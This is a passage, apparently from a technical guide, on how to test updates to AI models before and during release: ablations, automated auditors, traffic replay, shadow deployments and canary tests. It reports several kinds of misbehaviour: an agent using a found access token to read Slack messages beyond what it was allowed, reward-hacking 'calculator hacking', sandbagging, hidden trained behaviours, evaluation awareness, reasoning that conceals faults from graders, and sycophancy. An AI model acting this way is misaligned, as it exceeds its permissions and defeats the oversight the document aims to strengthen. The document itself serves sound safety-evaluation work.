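A weekly update usually contains several changes, so engineers still have to find the cause when a score falls. An ablation removes the changes one at a time. If an update has six changes, engineers test the full update and then six versions that each lack one change. This takes seven runs, while testing every combination would take 64. If the score recovers when they remove a new instruction about tone, that instruction is the likely cause.

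Removing changes one at a time from the full update is better than adding them one at a time to the old version, because some changes do harm only in combination. But if two changes each cause the same fault, removing only one of them won't fix it. When no single removal restores the score, engineers should also test each change alone on the old version.

### The Claude Code case

Anthropic used ablation to find one of the faults behind the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Its April 23 postmortem describes three changes that the company's tests failed to catch, each for a different reason.

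On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff, but users disagreed. The company added notices about the setting, found that most people kept the default anyway, and reversed the change on April 7. A larger test wouldn't have helped, because the company had misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence.

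The March 26 bug that kept erasing Claude's earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Test suites usually miss such bugs because they start every task in a fresh session. They do this with good reason, since Claude gained an unfair advantage in some of Anthropic's internal tests by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. Internal use of the product didn't reveal the bug either. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions, and an internal experiment with message queues made it harder to reproduce. A few tests that resumed an artificially aged session might have caught the bug before release.

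On April 16, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 along with an instruction to write shorter replies. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one by one, ran a broader test suite, and found a 3% drop in scores for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The drop hadn't shown up in the earlier weeks of testing because the original suite didn't contain the affected tasks. Even with the right tasks, the suite would have needed a large number of questions. If the drop was three percentage points from about 70%, a comparison using 500 separate questions per version would have detected it only about one time in six.

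The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like an inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but a measure of whether the model researches before it edits would be a useful addition to a coding suite.

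Anthropic promised to run a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public version. It is giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when it had that context, though Opus 4.6 did not. Any change that might make the model less intelligent will get a broader suite, a soak period and a gradual rollout. The gradual rollout would have helped most with the March 4 change, by showing how a small group of users reacted.

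### Which results should stop a release

*The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) advises developers of coding agents to follow pass rates over many runs rather than block a change because of one noisy run. This makes sense for ordinary quality, but a few safety results call for stricter rules. The company should write the rules before it sees the scores, when nobody has a reason to argue for an exception.

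- If the model gives a reply that it must never give, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, the release stops. Engineers can clear the result only by showing that the grader was wrong.
- If a safety measure falls by more than its limit, and a second run on new questions confirms the fall, the release stops. The limit should apply to the fixed baseline as well as to the previous version.
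- If the result is too uncertain to rule out an unacceptable loss, engineers add questions. On a 500-question test without pairing, an observed fall of one point is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 4.7. A company that can't accept a five-point loss shouldn't count this as a pass.
- If any other score moves, engineers investigate, but the release can continue.

The second run greatly reduces false alarms, but it misses some real losses. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting a loss, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The second run should therefore be larger than the first.

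### Using AI models as auditors

Writing good behavioral tests by hand takes researchers a lot of time, but AI models can now do much of this work. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates any tools, and holds a long conversation with the model under test. A judge model scores the transcript for problems such as deception and picks out the worst cases for people to read. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

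Petri searches broadly for problems, while Bloom measures one chosen behavior across many generated scenarios. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built suites for four behaviors in only a few days. To check the tool, they compared normal models with versions instructed to show ten odd traits. Bloom separated nine of the ten pairs. In the remaining pair, the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one did. The best judge model's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores, but on only 40 transcripts, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying that model's earlier mistakes.

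In those tests, the researchers told Bloom which trait to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied the harder task of finding an unknown fault. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it. An AI investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Giving it Petri transcripts lowered its success rate to 30.9%, because it often followed Petri's leads and explored less. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58%. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22%.

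Running the same audit again won't necessarily fix this, because some faults are consistently harder to find. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri transcripts, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41, so it makes sense to use both methods. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one would probably do better.

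Evaluation awareness also affects automated audits. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced more realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible messages, which reduced Claude models' stated suspicion of being tested by a median of 47%. But the changes also made the planted opportunities for misbehavior less obvious, and some models missed them. A lower rate of misbehavior could therefore mean that models noticed fewer opportunities to misbehave. A later Anthropic add-on makes the tests more realistic by running Petri with a model's real system prompt and supporting software.

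Automated auditing can shorten the search for new tests from weeks to days. But with success rates like those in *AuditBench*, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden fault.

### Looking for the three faults

Detecting Fault A, the rise from 2% to 3% in agreement with mistaken claims, would take about 3,800 ordinary conversations per version without pairing. Engineers can reduce that number by writing prompts that all contain a mistaken claim. If one real conversation in ten contains such a claim, agreement on these prompts would rise from 20% to 30%, and about 290 prompts would be enough. The suite should catch this fault before release, as long as the invented claims resemble the ones people make.

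Smaller increases are much harder to detect. A company that wanted to enforce a limit of 2.1% would need about 315,000 ordinary conversations per version, or 26,000 of the special prompts, to distinguish 2.1% from 2%.

Fault B produces a harmful reply in 1 of 100,000 conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, engineers would need about 300,000 ordinary prompts. They would need far fewer if they guessed the subject. Suppose the fault appears only in conversations about fasting, which make up 1 in 1,000 conversations, and affects 1% of them. Then 300 prompts about fasting would give the same 95% chance. An automated auditor may come across the subject, but engineers can't rely on that. Once someone has found the fault, engineers can add the fasting prompts to the suite to catch it if it returns.

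The suite is least useful against Fault C, the hidden capability. An unexpected rise in the score on an automated biology or hacking test would justify a fuller evaluation, but an unchanged score wouldn't rule the capability out. Petri and Bloom are unlikely to detect it, because they mainly test how a model tends to behave, and an auditor would need an expert attacker's skill to find out what this model can do.

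### Tests with no short version

Some slow evaluations, such as laboratory trials that measure whether a model helps novices, have no credible substitute that finishes in hours. A written biology test is faster, but its scores can stop reflecting what people can do in the lab.

Expert red-teaming can't be reduced to a short test suite either, because it has no fixed list of questions. AI auditors can do part of the search for flaws, but they miss too much to replace the experts.

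Similarly, a model's score on short tasks can only be extrapolated to work that lasts several days, because the model may do well on one-hour tasks and still fail when small mistakes build up over a week. A short suite can score a flattering reply in seconds, but it cannot measure how months of conversation affect a person's beliefs or dependence on the assistant.

Finally, a model may deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify the sandbagging models. A short suite also relies only on prompts and replies, so adding more questions wouldn't solve the problem.

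## Replaying past traffic and running a shadow deployment

Real users change the subject, leave out information the model needs, and return to something they said an hour ago. A prepared test suite can easily miss faults that appear only in conversations like these. Before releasing a new version, a company can test it on requests that people sent to the old one, using either stored conversations (traffic replay) or copies of live requests (shadow deployment).

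### How each method works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide OpenAI's form of traffic replay into five steps.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the live service as possible.
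3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that the company hasn't seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known faults, fix the grader's instructions for each, and measure how often each fault occurs. These rates are the forecast for the live service.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Checking each forecast after release tells the company how far to trust the next one.

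A shadow deployment runs on the live service itself.

1. Install the new version beside the old one, on the serving software that it would use after release.
2. Copy a share of incoming requests to the new version as they arrive.
3. Send users only the old version's replies, and store the new version's replies where users can't see them.
4. Grade both sets of replies, and compare delays, crashes and computing costs too.

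If the invented assistant's engineers copied 10% of its traffic for a day, they could compare the two versions on a million conversations.

Replay is easier to repeat than a shadow deployment because engineers can fix a fault and run the same conversations again. They can also run it at night, when fewer people use the service. At the speed assumed for the test suite, a million replies take about 17 hours. A shadow deployment has to keep up with live traffic even at the busiest hour, but it also tests the software around the model. Live traffic includes many sessions that have sat idle for over an hour, so a shadow deployment might have exposed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. A replay that rebuilt each conversation with separate software could easily have missed it.

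### Keeping the new version away from real tools

With both methods, users never see the new version's replies, so a harmful reply can't hurt them, but they may still care who reads their conversations. OpenAI's researchers automatically removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models.

An agent can do harm even if nobody sees its replies. Suppose a user asks the assistant to cancel a hotel booking, and the old version cancels it. If the shadow version has working tools, it will try to cancel the booking too, and it may cancel the wrong one. A replay weeks later could cancel a new booking that the user has made since. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast. Engineers therefore have to disconnect the new version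 from anything it could change and give it simulated tool results.

### How good OpenAI's forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

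They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions in only 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the test found no failures in any model and so couldn't show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

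The forecast rates were also usually fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7.

But simply assuming that each fault would stay as common as it was in the previous version worked about as well overall. The researchers had expected the simulation to do better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 faults but no better on average (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as evidence of an advantage). The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts.

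| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase no one could have predicted from the old rate. For harassment, however, the old rate was a much better predictor. More generally, the simulation was closer than the old rate on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

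A company can't use that pattern to choose between the two methods, because it doesn't know before release which rates will change. It still has a good reason to run the simulation, because it can't detect a bad update by assuming that nothing will change. Given the result, though, engineers should treat a small forecast change as noise and investigate a large one before believing it.

### Calculator hacking

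The worst forecast concerned a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing the intended work.

This habit was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated audit later found it in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so the audit could have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fault, and it was relatively common and already known to the researchers.

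Williams and colleagues were much less successful at forecasting how common the problem would be in GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An engineer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%. They accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

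The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts. They first looked at the actual rates a day later, so they couldn't have adjusted either set of forecasts to fit the results. But a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which did not beat estimates based on challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The April forecasts did, but their advantage shrank when the researchers corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't regard it as confirmed.

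### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live service, or because people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' stored messages again. The model and messages matched the live service, so any remaining gap between the simulated and actual rates came from the environment. They measured the effect of the messages by having GPT-5.4 answer stored messages from both GPT-5.2's users and its own in the same environment.

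Differences between the test environment and the live service caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. If they are right, better engineering should remove many of the worst errors. This also favors shadow deployment, which uses the live service's own software.

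The rate of a fault also changes while a single model is in use. For the median fault, the rate varied more within one deployment than between one version and the next, although the largest changes came between versions. Some of the variation within a deployment may be due to OpenAI's edits to the system prompt, so the researchers can't attribute all of it to users. A company that compares this week's rate with last month's may blame an update for a change that the update didn't cause, or miss a bad update because users sent easier requests that week. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

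Fault A raises the rate of agreement with mistaken claims from 2% to 3%, a 1.5-fold change, which is the same size as the simulation's median error. If engineers replayed only the new version and compared its 3% with the old version's live rate, they couldn't tell the fault from an ordinary forecasting error. They should replay both versions on the same recent conversations in the same environment, so that most distortions affect both rates. With 10,000 conversations, they would see about 200 cases from the old version and 300 from the new one, a difference far too large to be chance. A shadow deployment makes this comparison automatically, because both versions answer the same requests at the same time.

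### Whether the model can tell

A replayed conversation began with a real person, so it contains few of the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of ordinary tests as evaluations. It seemed to rely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mislabeled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

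A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about tests while it works. The researchers therefore had another model read GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs of "metagaming", or thinking about how someone will grade or monitor the work. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests. Explicit statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from those tests. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

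Newer models more often notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Because several models had done the original work, the increase from 0.76% may partly reflect Astra's greater tendency to suspect a test, as well as the replay being less realistic. OpenAI also found that Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring almost equally often in real and simulated use, which suggests the replay wasn't the main cause.

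The trend has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A company should therefore measure evaluation awareness in every replay instead of relying on the close match with GPT-5.2.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are the hardest models to replay. A single coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI's solution is to use a second AI model that simulates the tools. When the agent runs a command, the second model writes what the command would have returned.

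Williams and colleagues tested the approach on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the record of the original conversation, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated workspace where the simulator could run commands
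- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

The original record is useful partly because it preserves failures, such as a lost connection. The researchers say that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulator whose tools always worked would make a new model look safer than it is.

To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real end of a task and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds and used only tasks for which they had the complete code, so a first attempt on messier work would probably do worse.

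OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, and the simulated rates of misbehavior were close to the real ones. GPT-5.5 behaved worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI learned this from the simulation before release, without giving GPT-5.5 access to live systems for the test.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, lists the method among the techniques the company still uses. In the replay of 54,218 tasks, the graders flagged serious misbehavior by Astra 34 times and by GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. "Serious" here means something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra was flagged less often overall, but it searched for passwords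 and other credentials more often than Sol did.

The 53% fall in serious flags may overstate the improvement. OpenAI's graders judged misbehavior by reading each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to reveal misbehavior than Sol's, so some of the fall could come from graders missing faults they would have caught in Sol. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would stand out even without the reasoning, so graders probably missed more subtle dishonesty than deleted files.

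The simulator was also less convincing this time. A judge model chose the simulated version in 42.6% of comparisons, but the earlier test used an older judge, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside testers don't have access to a company's private conversations, so OpenAI's researchers tried a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to have their anonymized conversations published.

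Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Although the replayed conversations were two or three years old, the forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would show a given fault less often, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

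*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to more models. WildChat conversations brought out GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate. But for the six faults most connected with agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other faults. This isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

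Outside testers usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment faults rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can hardly detect without seeing the model's doubts.

Researchers can also use a public collection to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four AI companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether anything in each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

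This is odd, because Petri stages serious misbehavior such as deception and sabotage, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Everyday faults may be a good predictor of how a model will behave when the stakes are higher, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is true. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was OpenAI's o3, so the check can't rule out a bias that the company's models share.

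### What old conversations leave out

Replay ends after a single reply, so it can't show how users react. If the new version flatters people, some will enjoy it and some will stop trusting the assistant. A company can see these reactions only by letting real people use the new version, as in an A/B test. A shadow deployment has the same limitation as replay, because each user's next message responds to the old version's reply.

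For the same reason, both methods are weak on long conversations. When the new version writes the 40th reply in a conversation, the old version has written the first 39. Suppose that Fault A makes the assistant more likely to agree with a mistaken claim each time it has agreed with an earlier one. A replay would start from the old version's more honest replies and underestimate the problem. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is somewhat reassuring about the faults they track, but most of those can appear in a single reply.

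Their ChatGPT forecasts also leave out a lot of traffic. The researchers excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, requests from outside developers' products, the Codex coding tool, OpenAI's own employees, and the Temporary Chats that users can choose for privacy. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with a file attached, so replaying more conversations would not reveal a fault that appeared only when someone uploaded a medical report. A shadow deployment could include attachments, since it receives each request in full, but a company's privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from grading their conversations.

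Old conversations also contain only the requests that people thought were worth making. If an update makes the assistant good enough to manage someone's investments, few stored conversations will include that request. People will start asking after release, when they discover that it works. Copying live traffic doesn't help, because those users are still talking to the old version. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

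Replaying traffic can also miss faults that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Fault B, the new harmful reply, occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, so a million replays should contain about 10 cases if each replay includes the reply that goes wrong. If conversations average five replies and the engineers regenerate one at random from each, they should expect only two cases.

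Ten cases are enough for a rough estimate of a known fault, but Fault B is new, so somebody has to notice it first. When Williams and colleagues audited GPT-5.4's live traffic, they assumed that their search would catch any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least 10 times. The number of cases varies by chance, so by that standard a million replays would reveal Fault B only 54% of the time. The engineers would need about 1.6 million replays to find it 95% of the time.

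The researchers suggest that engineers could find rare faults with fewer replays by deliberately choosing more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble, then correcting for this when they calculate the overall rate. If Fault B appears only in conversations about fasting, as in the test-suite example, engineers could replay a day's worth of these, 10,000 conversations, and find 100 harmful replies, a rate of 1%. Fasting conversations are 1 in 1,000 of the total, so the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, replaying a million random conversations would find only about 10 harmful replies. This works only if engineers guess the right subject.

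Replaying even a large amount of traffic is unlikely to reveal Fault C, the hidden capability, because ordinary conversations never trigger it. The stored traffic might include a skilled attacker's failed attempts on the old version, but an attacker adapts to each answer, and a replay collects only one response from the new version.

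## Canary releases and A/B tests

In a canary release or an A/B test, some users talk to the new version, so engineers can see the user reactions that replay and shadow deployment leave out. They can count complaints and return visits, and they can grade long conversations in which the new version wrote every reply. But any harmful reply it writes reaches a real person.

Engineers use a canary release to catch damage before it reaches most users, so they start with a small group and may finish within hours. They use an A/B test to learn which version is better, which takes larger groups and often a week or more. The two overlap so much that Google's engineering guide *Canarying Releases* describes canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing.

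### Running the test

1. Choose how much traffic the new version will get, for example 1%.
2. Assign users at random to the new version or to a control group that keeps the old one, and leave each user in the same group throughout.
3. Before starting, write down the measures, the limit for each, how long the test will last, and which results will end it early.
4. Compare the two groups over the same period.
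5. Give the new version a larger share if it stays within the limits, and withdraw it if it doesn't.

Sending only a small share of traffic to a new release limits the damage if the release is faulty. In Google's example, a release that fails on 20% of requests gets 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. Someone watching the error rate for the whole service might overlook such a small rise, so engineers have to record results separately for each version.

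Companies usually assign users with a formula that turns each account's ID into a group number, so each user stays on the same version from one conversation to the next. Otherwise, nobody could tell which version had brought a user back. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a test that sorted users of an AI design tool into 1,000 groups this way. The control and the new version each got 1% of users for four days and then 10%.

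Companies should draw a new sample of users for each test. Otherwise the same people would receive every untested version and carry habits from one test into the next. *SAGE* (2026) describes an automated system that improves a chatbot's prompt and reassigns users for each round.

Engineers need a control group because people use an assistant differently on Monday and on Sunday. Google warns against replacing the old version completely and comparing the days before and after. But if the new version overloads servers that the two groups share, responses will slow down for both and the comparison will show no difference. Engineers therefore also need absolute limits, such as a maximum delay.

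Google suggests judging a canary by perhaps a dozen measures at most, ranked by how clearly they indicate a problem that users would notice. Engineers can track crashes and failed requests in the smallest stage and leave measures that need more data for a larger one. But an assistant can answer every request promptly and still answer badly, a kind of fault that canaries at Anthropic missed in August 2025, so engineers also have to grade the replies.

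Teams also have to decide how to weigh conflicting results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the team judged each new model by a stated target, a full list of "guardrail" measures, and hands-on testing. Because the team didn't adjust its significance tests for the number of measures, chance alone would sometimes produce an isolated improvement, so the team avoided relying on any single favorable number.

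### Checking before the test ends

An ordinary significance test with a 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm if engineers look at the result only once, at the planned end. Most people look sooner. If they look every day for a week and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 17%, because a chance result on any one day is enough to stop the test. Seven independent tests would have a 30% chance, but the daily results are related because each day's total includes the data from earlier days.

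Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated an extreme case of repeated checking. They ran 100 comparisons of two identical versions and checked for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 observations per version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. The sequential test the researchers had developed at Netflix raised none.

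A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. Pocock's method applies the same stricter threshold every time. For seven checks, the p-value must be below about 0.013 instead of 0.05. The O'Brien–Fleming method sets an extremely strict threshold at the first check and relaxes it almost to the ordinary level by the last. Pocock's method is usually the better choice for a canary because it lets engineers stop a clearly harmful version sooner.

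Both methods require planning the number of checks. Netflix's test allows any number of checks, but its margin of error is wider. After 5,000 observations, the margin is about twice that of the ordinary method it replaces, so the same precision takes roughly four times as much data. The wider margin hardly matters for large faults. When a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices, the test detected it in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the company's earlier approach would have taken at least 30 minutes.

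A/B tests usually have a deadline, so engineers can save time by predicting the final result and stopping early. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this developed at Meta. From the fifth day, the software estimates the probability that a new feature would pass if the test ran to the end, and it recommends stopping when that probability is very high or very low. On about 2,000 experiments, this cut the average length from 14 days to 8, which is still too long for an assistant that changes every week.

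These guarantees hold only if people follow the rule. If the team keeps collecting data after the software recommends abandoning a feature, the feature gets extra chances to pass by luck. Perini and colleagues propose having an automated agent enforce the decision. They also warn that a test stopped early on a good result tends to exaggerate the benefit, because a lucky run of data is part of why it stopped.

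A company running a safety canary can stop it early if it finds harm, but it shouldn't widen the release early even if the first day looks good, because a rare fault can take the full period to appear.

### What a 1% canary can find

Suppose the engineers of the invented assistant send version 1 to 1% of traffic, or 100,000 conversations a day, and use another 1% as the control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting Fault A, the rise from 2% to 3% in how often the assistant agrees with mistaken claims, they need about 3,800 graded conversations per version, as in the test suite. Each version handles that many in about 55 minutes. In that time, Fault A affects about 38 additional conversations, compared with 100,000 a day after a full release.

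In practice they would need more, because graders make mistakes. If the grader catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, the measured rates are about 2.6% and 3.4%, and the requirement rises to about 7,200. Conversations with the same person also tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than conversations with different people. A full day would still be more than enough, and it would include both daytime and nighttime users.

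At Fault B's rate of 1 in 100,000, the canary contains one harmful reply a day on average. Even if the engineers recognize every case, they need three days to collect the 300,000 conversations that give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A single case could be enough to implicate the update. If both versions were equally likely to give such a reply, a lone case would occur in the canary only 1% of the time. But to know that it was the only case, the engineers would have to search almost 30 million conversations with the old version for the same kind of reply.

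If they find nothing at all, they can use the rule of three to work out how common the fault might still be. Let *p* be its true rate. The chance of *n* clean conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can't rule out a complication rate of 3%.

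If a 1% canary runs for one day without a harmful reply, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, three times the rate of Fault B. At full release, that rate would produce 300 harmful replies a day.

| Canary's share of traffic | Time to collect 3,800 conversations (Fault A) | Time to collect 300,000 (Fault B) | Harmful replies a day that full release could still bring after one clean day |
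|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 minutes | 3 days | up to 300 |
| 5% | 11 minutes | 14 hours | up to 60 |
| 10% | 5 minutes | 7 hours | up to 30 |

A larger canary collects data faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of people harmed in the process. With Fault B, 300,000 conversations contain three harmful replies on average, whether they take three days or seven hours. Delay also harms more people when the canary is larger. If staff need a day to recognize the fault and withdraw the version, one more person receives a harmful reply in a 1% canary and ten more do in a 10% canary.

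The canary gives no signal of Fault C, the hidden capability. The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a fault occurs in traffic like the canary's, and ordinary users never trigger this one. Even after 300 million conversations, the engineers would see the same clean record whether or not the fault was present. A skilled attacker in the 1% might find it, but is unlikely to report it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

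An A/B test can also favor the faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring the model's responses. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

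The update then went through four kinds of review.

- **Offline evaluations** generally looked good, including those of behavior. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy.
- **Safety evaluations** that could block a launch concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of problems such as deception mainly to track progress.
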